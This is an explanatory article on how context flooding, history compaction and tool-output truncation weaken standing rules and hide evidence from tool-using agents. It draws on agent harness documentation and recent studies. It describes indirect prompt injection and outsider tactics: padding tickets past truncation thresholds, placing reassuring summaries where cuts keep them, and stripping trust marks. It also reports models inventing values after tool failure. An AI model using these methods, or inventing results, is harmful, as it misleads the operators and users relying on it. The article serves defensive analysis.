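# Context-window flooding and output truncation as attack surfaces for tool-using language models

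## How a tool-using model's prompt is put together, and where length limits act

A language model that uses tools can search the web, read files, query databases and run programs. Each tool returns text, which the model reads before it chooses its next action. Much of this text comes from strangers, such as the owner of a web page, a customer who files a ticket, or a programmer whose code writes a log. The prompt, meaning everything the model reads in one call, has a limited length, so whoever supplies text can affect the model through the text's length and position as well as its content. Flooding means filling the prompt with so much text that other content has less influence or no longer fits. Truncation means cutting a text at a length limit and discarding or setting aside the rest. Engineers use truncation to defend against flooding, but it creates another weakness, because the part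 removed may contain something the model needed.

Length is measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in and produce in one call, so the prompt and the answer share the same space. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the count also includes reasoning tokens, which some models produce to work through a problem before they answer. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Older models have smaller windows. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 150,000 words.

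### One step of an agent

A model by itself only turns text into text. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and trims its history. Engineers call a model working inside a harness an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) traces the agent's basic cycle to ReAct, a method that interleaved a model's reasoning with its actions. It also cites a comparison in which the same model solved 2% of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. Findings about how a model handles long text usually apply to one combination of model and harness.

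*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its prompt and uses tools. The prompt is a list of items that starts with a system message, the tool descriptions and the developer's instructions. The harness then adds a note on which folders and commands the agent may use, any instructions the user keeps for all sessions, and the current working directory. The user's request comes last. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the tool output (the text the tool returns) to the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

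In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. Everything a tool returns therefore stays in the prompt until the harness removes it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example in which an agent fixes failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets a log with three failures, reads two source files, edits one, and runs the tests again. When it reports success, the prompt contains two logs and two whole files. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

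The harness puts tool outputs in the same prompt as the instructions, and Anthropic's software kit for building agents puts them in the same type of message as the user's words. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. Gertler and colleagues mention a reported weakness in a coding agent connected to a Supabase database. The agent treated ordinary users' text like commands from trusted people, so a stranger's text could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to run.

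Flooding can help such an injection, but it does not depend on one. Thousands of harmless log lines with no instructions in them can still displace a standing rule, which is an instruction from the operator or user that should hold for the whole session, such as "do not delete without asking". Researchers also call standing rules policies, constraints or side constraints.

### How much room there is

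The advertised window overstates the space for which rules and tool outputs compete. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, subtracts what the harness has already committed:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

Fixed overhead covers the system text, the tool descriptions and the final request. Reserved output is the space kept free for the model's response. From the effective budget Santos-Grueiro then sets aside room for the standing rules in force, and what remains is the data budget. The pressure on it is a ratio:

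ρ = candidate data ÷ data budget

Candidate data means all the tool outputs, messages and notes that the harness would include if it could. When ρ is below 1, everything fits. When ρ is above 1, the harness has to drop or shorten some of the data, or stop.

For example, a 200,000-token window with 15,000 tokens of overhead and 16,000 reserved for output has an effective budget of 169,000 tokens. Five tool outputs of 50,000 tokens each total 250,000, so ρ is about 1.5 and 81,000 tokens must be removed. This calculation ignores the space for rules, but 2,000 tokens of rules would only raise ρ from 1.48 to 1.50. The overhead figure is an assumption, and real values vary a good deal. In a simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt alone takes 4,200 tokens, and tool descriptions can add much more unless the harness loads them only on demand.

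The same arithmetic shows what a larger window or a cap on each output would buy, with overhead and reserve unchanged:

| Context window | Tokens per output | ρ after five outputs | Output that takes ρ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50,000 | 1.48 | 4th |
| 200,000 | 25,000 | 0.74 | 7th |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.26 | 20th |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 0.13 | 39th |

An outsider who controls one web page supplies perhaps one of those outputs, and can fill a large window only if the agent returns many times or other long material is already there. Routine benchmark tasks stay far below the limit. In the recorded sessions that Santos-Grueiro examined, ρ never rose above 0.113, and the replay experiments built on them had to raise the pressure artificially. However, many harnesses start trimming long before the model's window is full, and in those cases the formula should use the harness's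 smaller limit.

### Where limits act and what happens there

Length limits can apply to a text at six points before it reaches the model, and the effects range from a clear error to text being lost without anyone noticing.

The tool is the first place a length limit can act. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* describes a tool that fetches Twitter posts in pages of 100 objects by default. The remaining posts are still available, but the model sees only the first page unless it requests the next.

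Next, the harness may cap the length of any single tool output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default cap is 25,000 tokens for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools, with a warning from 10,000. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a result over the cap to disk and puts a file reference in the conversation. This is a simple form of spilling, which means saving a large tool output to storage and giving the model a preview and a way to read the rest. Xpoz, however, reports that under the same cap a response of 25,013 tokens produced an error and none of the content.

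The cap can also differ between tools. A tool's author can declare a higher threshold for text, up to 500,000 characters, which overrides the operator's general setting for that tool. At about four characters per token, 500,000 characters is about 125,000 tokens, or three quarters of the effective budget in the example above.

History trimming acts on the conversation as a whole. OpenAI's programming library describes two settings for developers who call its models. By default, an oversized request fails with an error. Under "auto", the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, and the request succeeds. Users are likely to have stated the rules for the session at the beginning. *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that "auto" cut anything above roughly 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000 on several models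 with much larger windows. This is one developer's observation, but it is a reason to measure where trimming starts instead of relying on the documented figure.

Many harnesses compact the conversation history before they drop anything, replacing older parts with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Bolin explains that the replacement now includes an encrypted item, so an operator cannot simply read it to check whether a rule survived. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file. This is close to pinning, which means keeping a standing rule outside the text that may be trimmed and inserting it again after each compaction. If a single enormous output refills the window after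 every summary, Claude Code stops compacting after a few attempts and shows an error.

Security filters also have length limits. A filter may examine a tool output before the model reads it, or an action before the harness carries it out, and its inspection window is the amount of text it examines at once. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's list of errors for this mode includes one for a transcript that exceeded the classifier's context window, so the operator learns of the problem. But if a filter examines only the start of a tool output and passes on the whole, it produces no error, and the model also reads the part that the filter didn't check.

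The last limit is the model's own context window, where failures are mostly visible. According to Anthropic, older Claude models reject a request if the input and the reserved output together exceed the window. From the Claude 4.5 generation on, the service accepts the request, and if the response then reaches the limit, it stops and returns a code identifying the cause. Anthropic also says that when the service rejects a request as too long, Claude Code tries again with less space reserved for output and, if that cannot work, compacts the history. The harness can therefore turn a visible failure into a silent loss, because it repairs the failure by removing text. An operator looking for silent losses should start with the trimming, the compaction and the filters.

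### The earlier idea of "context window overflow"

Early warnings placed the problem in the model itself. *Context window overflow*, a July 2024 security article from Amazon Web Services, compared the danger to buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program accepts more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The article described the context window as a queue in which each new token pushes out the oldest. In its simplified example of a 20-token window, a long user message pushes out the system prompt word by word until only the user's instructions remain.

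The picture fits software that drops the oldest text first, as some chat interfaces do, but not compaction or a service that refuses an oversized request or stops with a stated reason. The article's evidence is also thin. Its examples show how the model responds to a misleading statement or an improper request after a long filler, but not how it responds to the same text without the filler, so ordinary prompt injection would explain the results equally well. One example counts a table headed by John Doe and Jane Smith as a leak of personal data, though a model could easily have invented those names.

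Two points from AWS's guidance still hold. AWS noted that applications often set a smaller window than the model allows, so overflow can happen in the application even when the input would fit in the model's window. It also advised developers to count the system prompt, the retrieved text and the expected answer together, which is the idea behind the effective budget. Its advice to keep the window size out of error messages is less useful where vendors publish their default limits.

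### The attacker, and three different outcomes

The attacker in what follows is an outsider. Santos-Grueiro's examples are someone who opens a pull request (a proposed code change) whose logs a repository agent reads, a customer whose ticket a support agent handles, and someone who emails a company that uses an AI assistant. Attackers control the content's wording and length, where text appears within it, how often it repeats and when it arrives. They do not control the model or the harness, and they cannot edit the system prompt. Studies of deliberate attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

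Long content can cause harm in three ways. Dilution is the weakening of an instruction that is still in the prompt, as other text accumulates. It can occur at any pressure, including a ρ far below 1, and a larger window does not prevent it. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot. Eviction is the removal of earlier text from the prompt to make room. If that text included an instruction, the model cannot recover it. Third, a limit can cut off the part of a tool output that the model or the filter needed, even though the rules are intact.

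The exact prompt that the harness sent is the best evidence of whether a rule was diluted or removed. If the rule is there and the model didn't follow it, dilution may be the cause, but the model might have broken the rule anyway. If the rule is missing, the harness removed it. Summaries make this check harder because they can leave something in the prompt that looks like the rule but permits what the original forbade. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a summary turns a rule to delete files only if a certain verification succeeds into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". None of these outcomes is itself a harmful action, so whether the model then does something forbidden has to be measured separately.

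All three can also happen in ordinary work, without an attacker. Long test logs, planning notes and routine conversation can crowd out early instructions just as a deliberate flood can. A rule missing from a prompt therefore does not prove that anyone attacked the system, and a repair that depends on recognizing hostile text will miss the accidental cases.

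## What is hidden when a tool output is cut

A harness that shortens a tool output usually chooses what to keep by position, whatever the text contains. Imagine a test run that prints 1,000 lines. Line 20 warns that the tests are using the live customer database, line 480 reports the only failing test, and the last line gives the totals. With room for 200 lines, three common cuts give the model different pictures of the same run:

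| What the harness keeps | Database warning (line 20) | Failing test (line 480) | Totals (line 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 lines | In view | Missing | Missing |
| Last 200 lines | Missing | Missing | In view |
| First 100 and last 100 | In view | Missing | In view |

All three lose the failing test. If the harness keeps only the beginning, every test result in view is a pass.

### What each cut loses

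In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined how seven agent frameworks handle long tool outputs. The core library of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, keeps only the first 500 characters. smolagents removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks don't cut tool outputs at all, so only the context window limits their length.

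Keeping only the end of an output suits logs, because programs tend to print their outcome last. In a course on building harnesses, Vercel recommends this for shell commands, with a limit of 5,000 characters. But the model loses any early warnings and, in a table, the column headings. Keeping both ends, the default in the software library behind ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management*, works well for a report with an introduction and a conclusion, but badly for a long list, where most of the records are in the middle.

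Some software prunes structured data instead of cutting it off partway. JSON, a common format for tool outputs, stores data in named fields and lists. ToolRegistry can shorten a JSON list and add a count of the omitted items, while keeping the result readable by programs. In its example, the model receives two items and a note that 198 more are missing. The note gives the number of missing items, but any of them could contradict the two that are shown.

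A cap on the number of results drops those that come late in the order. Vercel, for example, suggests that a text search return at most 50 matches along with the total count. The dropped results are not necessarily the least important. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) points out that the file searches coding agents use list results by folder, without ranking them by relevance.

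Gumloop's *Why Did My Sandbox Output Get Truncated?*, a help page from an automation company, last updated in March 2026, gives the example of a tool that returns 51,736 characters in about 420 lines. The model receives roughly the first 2,000 characters and the last 1,000, so about 94% of the output is hidden unless the model asks for more. At the average line length, it receives about 16 lines from the top and 8 from the bottom. A warning on line 30, a failing test on line 200, or a record in the middle that contradicts the opening lines would be hidden. Gumloop saves the full text to a file and tells the agent where the file is, what format it is in and how to read it.

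Most Gumloop tools pass outputs of up to 8,000 characters to the model whole, but cut a slightly longer output to a preview of about 3,000. A few extra characters can therefore hide about 5,000 characters from the model.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how uneven the loss can be in structured data, using an agent that diagnosed faults from recordings of Linux system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool outputs (34%), although the largest prompt took up less than 6% of the context window. The harness cut at a fixed number of characters and the fields always came in the same order, so one list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, while a list later in the same outputs reached it in 4.7%.

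The early list covered processes that started during the recording, and the late list covered those already running. On two test applications, the agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults in new processes but only 0 to 24 of 60 in existing ones. This difference doesn't prove that the cut caused the errors, since faults in existing processes may also be harder to diagnose. The loss of data itself is certain. In a replay of a recording from a real deployment, the listing was 33,370 characters long and the limit was 6,000, so the model would have received 30 of the 118 early records and none of the 128 late ones, which held the evidence of the fault.

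### Announced and silent cuts

A cut is announced if the text that reaches the model includes a notice that something is missing. ToolRegistry, for example, puts the original and shortened lengths at the top. If it has stored the full text, it adds an identifier that the model can use to read the rest. Unless the operator turns on storage, which is off by default, the model can recover the missing text only by running the tool again.

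When a tool output is cut silently, the prompt contains no record of its original length. If a harness cuts a list of 80 unpaid invoices to 50, the result looks like a complete list of 50, and the model may report 50 as the total. Conventional programs often stop with an error when they read a broken file. According to *Silent Tool Truncation*, a blog article about agent frameworks, a model instead answers from the part it has, with no sign of doubt.

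A crude cut sometimes leaves a clue, such as a sentence that breaks off. In Sehgal and colleagues' harness, every shortened output became invalid JSON because the cut removed the closing brackets. A cut at the end of a line or record leaves no such clue, so without a notice it may be harder to detect. This is an inference, as the study did not compare how well models notice the two kinds of cut.

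*Silent Tool Truncation* also describes a case from 2025 in which tools connected to Claude Code returned responses of about 8,000 characters, but only about 700 reached the model. It links to issue 2638 in Claude Code's public bug tracker and attributes the fault partly to an overflowing buffer, which holds a program's output temporarily. According to the article, the user could find the full response on disk, but the model never received it. Elsewhere, however, it describes the 700 characters as a display limit, which would mean that the model received everything and only the user saw a fragment. The article calls the problem brief but does not identify a fix. The case is weak evidence of what the model received, and it gives no reason to think that current versions behave this way.

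Notices that an output was cut can also fail. Groq runs models for developers and lets them connect tools. In *Content truncated*, a Groq customer complains that large outputs reached the model with a notice that the full text was available in the response, when the model had only a shortened version with required fields missing. *Tool response truncation on MCP connector responses that previously worked*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a different failure. The developer's tool returns a list of the fields and filters that ChatGPT may use in later searches. After ChatGPT began to shorten that list, it built invalid searches. When asked what had happened, ChatGPT quoted an error about truncation, so the notice was available to it by then but had not prevented the mistakes. Each report comes from a single user.

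The same loss can affect text that an agent writes. *Silent Data Truncation*, part of a specification for command-line tools, gives the example of an agent that adds 11 tags to a record that can hold only 10. The tool drops the last tag and reports success. If that tag marked the record as confidential, the agent would continue as if the tag had been saved.

### Whether models notice

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, came close to testing this directly. They asked a model for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, and made every tool response unusable. In one version, the response broke off before the value but still carried the status "ok". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering in 3.5% to 10.5% of cases, depending on its system prompt.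 When the response carried an error status, the rate was 0% to 1.2%.

With 86 cases per condition, those figures amount to three to nine bad responses compared with at most one, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The cut was also easy to notice, because the question asked for one value and that value was missing. Placeholders that hid the value misled the model far more often, in up to 46.5% of cases. A shortened list is probably harder for the model than the cut that Sethi and colleagues tested, since it can calculate a plausible total from the remaining items.

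When a truncation notice is present, agents often act on it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analyzed 600 recorded sessions of coding agents running on two open-weight models. Only 518 of 56,164 tool outputs, just under 1%, carried a truncation notice, but 61% of the sessions contained at least one. When the notice explained how to recover, for instance by narrowing the search, the agent's next action did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 44.0% when the notice gave no instructions.

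There were only 50 bare notices, and they weren't assigned at random, so the advice may not account for the whole difference. The recordings also don't show whether the agents found what was missing. Since Kumar and Pandey searched for notices, their count excludes cuts made without a notice.

Agents seem much less likely to ask for the next part of the same output. Petrova and colleagues studied logs from software that passes tool outputs to coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The outputs of some types of call often exceeded a budget of 8,000 tokens. For one type of project record, 37% of requests did. Yet the researchers found no request for a second part. They did not confirm this outside their own deployment. They also counted only explicit requests for the next part, so they would have missed an agent that ran a narrower search instead, as many did in Kumar and Pandey's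 recordings.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites this result and another study in which agents rarely retrieved outputs that the harness had moved to storage. If agents generally behave this way, they may often leave the 94% in Gumloop's example unread, even though they know where to find it.

Losing part of a tool output does not always lead to a wrong answer. Sehgal and colleagues ran their agent on faults in newly started processes, 15 times with the fixed-length cut and 15 times with a repaired harness that kept records intact. The agent named the right process in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of the 15 without it. But with the cut, it made a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53 and ran 32 computations instead of 18.

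The researchers then reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the list naming the faulty process. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent again succeeded in all 15 runs, with a median of 76 calls. The process was the busiest in the recording, so it also appeared at the top of other tables, where a quiet process would not. On the recording from the real deployment, where the faulty service did not stand out, the agent found it in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the cut. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would fall in the repaired group by chance about 12% of the time. The result fits the idea that cuts do most harm when evidence appears in only one place, but there are too few runs to establish it.

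### Default limits in major coding agents

How much text it takes to trigger a cut depends on the agent. The table converts tokens at about four characters each.

| Agent and type of output | Default limit | Approximate characters | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tools connected through MCP | 25,000 tokens | 100,000 | Saves the output and gives the model a file reference |
| Claude Code, shell commands | 30,000 characters | 30,000 | Removes the middle |
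| Codex, code mode | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 | Shortens the result and states its original token count |
| Codex, other tool outputs | Depends on the model | Varies | Shortens the output |
| Gemini CLI, shell commands and MCP tools | 40,000 characters | 40,000 | Saves the full output to a temporary file |

The description of how Claude Code cuts shell command output comes from an August 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. The number comes from *Execution Environment*, an unofficial reference for version 2.1.100, which also gives a maximum of 150,000 characters. Since April 2026, tool authors have been able to declare higher thresholds for MCP tools. Before then, Anthropic explains, database schemas and full file-tree listings could hit the general cap.

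Codex has changed more. In *Bluesky Thread* (2025), a page of social media posts from that November, the programmer Mario Zechner complains that Codex cut any output over 256 lines or 10 kilobytes. The model saw the first and last 128 lines. Codex's instructions to its model included the same limit, and in December 2025 the contributor dylan-hurd-oai (2025) submitted a change to update them.

A sample configuration file from OpenAI now includes a setting for the number of tokens stored per tool output. The file uses 12,000 as an example, and if the operator omits the setting, the default depends on the model. The 10,000-token figure applies to code mode, in which the model writes a program that calls tools. It comes from *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results*, a change to Codex's source code that also lets the model choose a different budget. Since version 0.152.0, which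 OpenAI released on September 1, 2026, operators can set a separate limit for each MCP tool, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026).

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, originally shortened only shell output. In 2026 the contributor SandyTao520 proposed extending the limit to MCP tools and saving the full text to a temporary file.

### What an outsider can gain from a predictable cut

Researchers have measured the deliberate use of truncation less than flooding. Santos-Grueiro's replay experiments, for example, purposely raised the pressure on the prompt, but none of the experiments on shortened outputs described above included an attacker. What an outsider could gain from a cut therefore has to be inferred from documented limits.

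Padding is most useful to someone who can add text but not delete it. The owner of a web page can leave out an unwelcome fact, but a customer who wants to hide a support worker's note can't delete it from the ticket. The customer may, however, be able to add long messages after it. Under Gumloop's limits, the model receives a 4,000-character ticket whole. If the customer adds 5,000 characters to the end, the ticket passes the 8,000-character threshold, and the model no longer receives a note 2,500 characters from the start. The full ticket still contains the note, so a person who checks it later finds nothing missing.

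An outsider who knows how the harness truncates output can also place text where it will survive. For example, if the harness cuts the middle of a log and keeps the end, code submitted by a stranger could print a reassuring summary after the tests. The model would then receive the summary without the test failure that was cut.

When a limit caps the number of items, their order determines which ones are kept. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* reports that Claude caps the combined list of tools from all connected services at 256. This cap applies to the tools available to the model, not to their outputs, but it illustrates the problem. If such a list were in alphabetical order, a supplier could choose names that made its tools more likely to be kept.

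Ranking first within the visible part may matter less than being visible. Petrova and colleagues gave five models a bug report and a list of files, and asked which file was most likely to contain the relevant code. A better ranking raised the share of lists with the right file at the top from 50% to at least 70%, but accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for every model, and not always upward. The test used only cases in which the file search had found the right file, so it did not measure how losing that file would affect accuracy. The result suggests that, for lists of up to 50 file paths, an outsider would gain little by moving an item down the list unless the item fell past the cut.

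Padding hides failures only if the agent doesn't search the saved output for them. An attacker who can add only a short comment may also be unable to push an output over a limit of 40,000 characters.

Some harnesses put marks before and after outside text to label it as untrusted. If a harness adds these marks before shortening the text, the cut could remove them. Keeping only the beginning removes the closing mark, so later text in the same message may look untrusted as well. It is more dangerous to keep only the end, because the opening mark is lost and the outsider's text arrives without its label.

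Removing the middle can cause a different error when one output contains several documents. If the harness keeps the opening marker and first lines of a trusted document, then the last lines of an untrusted one, the untrusted text will appear under the trusted document's label.

Sehgal and colleagues' broken JSON shows that cutting output at a fixed length easily removes closing punctuation, but they did not test marks of trust. Codex and similar harnesses keep each tool output in a separate item of the prompt, so losing a mark inside one item would not by itself merge that item with the next. How much a missing mark changes a model's behavior remains to be measured.

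## How long outputs weaken instructions that are still in the prompt

A long tool output can make a model less likely to follow an instruction even when the harness truncates nothing. To demonstrate this, researchers have to keep the instruction fixed and change only the text around it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using histories from tool-using agents. They put a rule in the first user message, such as an order to draft emails but never send them, and followed it with other work until the history reached about 100,000 tokens. gpt-oss-120b then complied in 73.4% of cases, compared with 27.8% when the history contained no such rule. When they replaced the history with a short summary and put the rule right after it, compliance rose to 99.7%.

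The distant rule had little effect on two smaller models. In a version with two possible answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the compliant one 45.7% of the time with the rule in its history and 44.5% without it. For Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 39.3% and 37.9%. Both models exceeded 99% when the rule came last.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Putting the rule after a summary both shortened the prompt and moved the rule closer to the request, so either change could explain the improvement. The researchers also built each history by joining about seven separate sessions, so a model might reasonably have thought the rule belonged to an earlier job.

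Early research on long prompts studied how well models used facts rather than how well they followed rules. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Chroma, a database company, popularized the term "context rot" with a 2025 report that found models became less reliable on simple tasks as the input grew. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, an article from June 2025, describes a Databricks study in which Llama 3.1 405B began to lose accuracy at around 32,000 tokens. A common failure in that study was for models to summarize the text they had received and ignore the instructions.

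### Padding an agent's prompt

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how added text affects an agent's task performance and its refusals. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools. It covers eight categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, and also includes harmless tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect the added text more than the task's difficulty.

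The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual texts on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks. They scored each task by the steps the agent completed and used a second model to judge whether the agent had refused. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model and advertised window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
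|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Fell by about 10 points | Fell slightly, then rose near the model's limit |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |

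Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate is uncertain. The abstract gives about 10%, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. Either way, the agent refused less often but did not become more capable of harm, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks had collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is also hard to interpret, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. The harmless tasks are better evidence of dilution, since the agent had no reason to refuse them and the full instructions were still in the prompt.

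Padding after the task did more damage than padding before it in both models the researchers compared. It is also the more realistic case for tool-using models, because tool outputs arrive after the user's request. Among the types of padding, fiction harmed GPT-4.1-nano the least, followed by related texts and random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks harmed it the most.

Agents sometimes refused only after using tools, and longer padding made these late refusals a larger share of the total, especially for Grok 4 Fast. By then, an agent may already have gathered private data or contacted an outside service.

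None of the padding was tool output, and Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that real logs or code might have a different effect. They tested no Claude models, and they reached some models through services that may add their own filters. All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. They also measured refusals learned in training, which may not weaken the same way as a standing rule in the prompt.

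### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well 12 models followed standing rules in 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigating a simulated server fault read a policy file with eight rules at its second turn. Three rules required something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the response against all eight rules.

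Gamage ran the same conversation in three versions. One had no added text. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third added similarly long descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, to separate the effect of length from the effect of meaning.

In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every response still included the incident number. These are results from the arm without added text, with 30 trials for each figure:

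| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turns 5 / 16 / 25 | Qwen 3.5, turns 5 / 16 / 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% / 93% / 100% | 47% / 40% / 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% / 33% / 20% | 60% / 27% / 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% / 77% / 53% | 100% / 100% / 93% |
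| No headers | 100% / 93% / 87% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| No first person | 100% / 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% / 93% |
| No use of "however" | 100% / 97% / 100% | 100% / 97% / 100% |

The table only partly supports Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. In Mistral Large 3, two of the five prohibitions account for most of the decline. In Qwen 3.5, only the ban on bullet points weakened much, and the model usually left out the required audit marker from the start. Bullet points and code blocks are common in technical reports, so the rules that weakened most may be those that conflict with how a model usually writes.

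If prohibitions do weaken first, checking only the required items could mislead an operator. For example, a dashboard that counts incident numbers would show perfect compliance even if the agent violated a prohibition in most of its reports.

Gamage kept per-rule records for only four models. Two of these were Nemotron 120B, which gave erratic results, and Gemma 4 31B, which was nearly unaffected, with two violations in 363 trials. Gamage could not determine why. The remaining eight models followed no common pattern. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its results cannot show a decline. Without added text, GPT-4.1's failure rate varied between 3% and 33% with no steady trend.

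Gamage tested neutral descriptions on only two models. The cloud-tool descriptions raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral text reproduced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, which leaves the rest to the meaning of the text. Gamage picked these models because they showed the largest and most consistent increases, so the size of the increases may be overestimated. Neither is among the four models with records for each rule, so it is unknown whether meaning or length drove the decline in Mistral Large 3.

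The longest prompts were about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so an outsider who can register extra tools with an agent could add this kind of text without pushing anything out of the window. Gamage expects tool outputs to have the same effect but did not test them separately.

### Safe turn depth and the reach of the study

Gamage proposes a measure called safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at turn 10.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 16.7.

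Fifty percent compliance is a poor threshold for a security rule, because an agent at its "safe" depth breaks the rule in half of its responses. An operator who wanted 90% compliance would find no safe depth for Mistral Large 3 in these tests, because its compliance had already fallen to 73% at turn 5.

The figure of 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5 also doesn't fit Gamage's definition, which uses the trials with the added cloud tools. Compliance in those trials was only 10% at turn 5, and the published figure instead matches the trials without added text. An operator whose agent loads many tools would act too late by following Gamage's advice to repeat the rules at least every seven turns.

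All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage chose them because a program can check them exactly, and argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on disclosing server names. Gamage says the next step is to test real security rules. Models might follow those rules for longer, because safety training already discourages revealing credentials but not using bullet points.

The agent used a tool to read the rules from the policy file after the user told it to acknowledge them. The system prompt contained only the agent's role and task, although the abstract describes the rules as system-prompt instructions. Many developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over tool outputs, so the agent might follow the same rules more reliably if they were in the system prompt.

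The experiment resembles the work of an agent that looks up a company policy during a task. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for this situation, gives agents policies of 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The agent must still follow their details dozens of tool calls after reading them.

### Possible causes

The most common explanation concerns attention, the calculation by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model gives every earlier token i a score s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

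share of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Each added token makes the denominator in the attention calculation larger. Suppose a rule is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary one. With n other tokens in the prompt, the rule's share of attention is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + n), which falls from 50% at 1,000 other tokens to 9% at 10,000 and 1% at 100,000. Real models repeat this calculation many times in each layer, and training can teach them to score an important instruction far above everything else, so a rule's influence need not shrink this way.

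Gamage calls the attention account a hypothesis because companies that sell access to models don't reveal the attention values. *StateGate* (2026) assumes that the chance of a model following an instruction approaches zero as the prompt grows. From this it derives that if a model follows each of m rules independently with probability at most q, it follows all of them with probability at most qᵐ. For example, a model that follows each of eight rules 95% of the time would follow all eight only 66% of the time.

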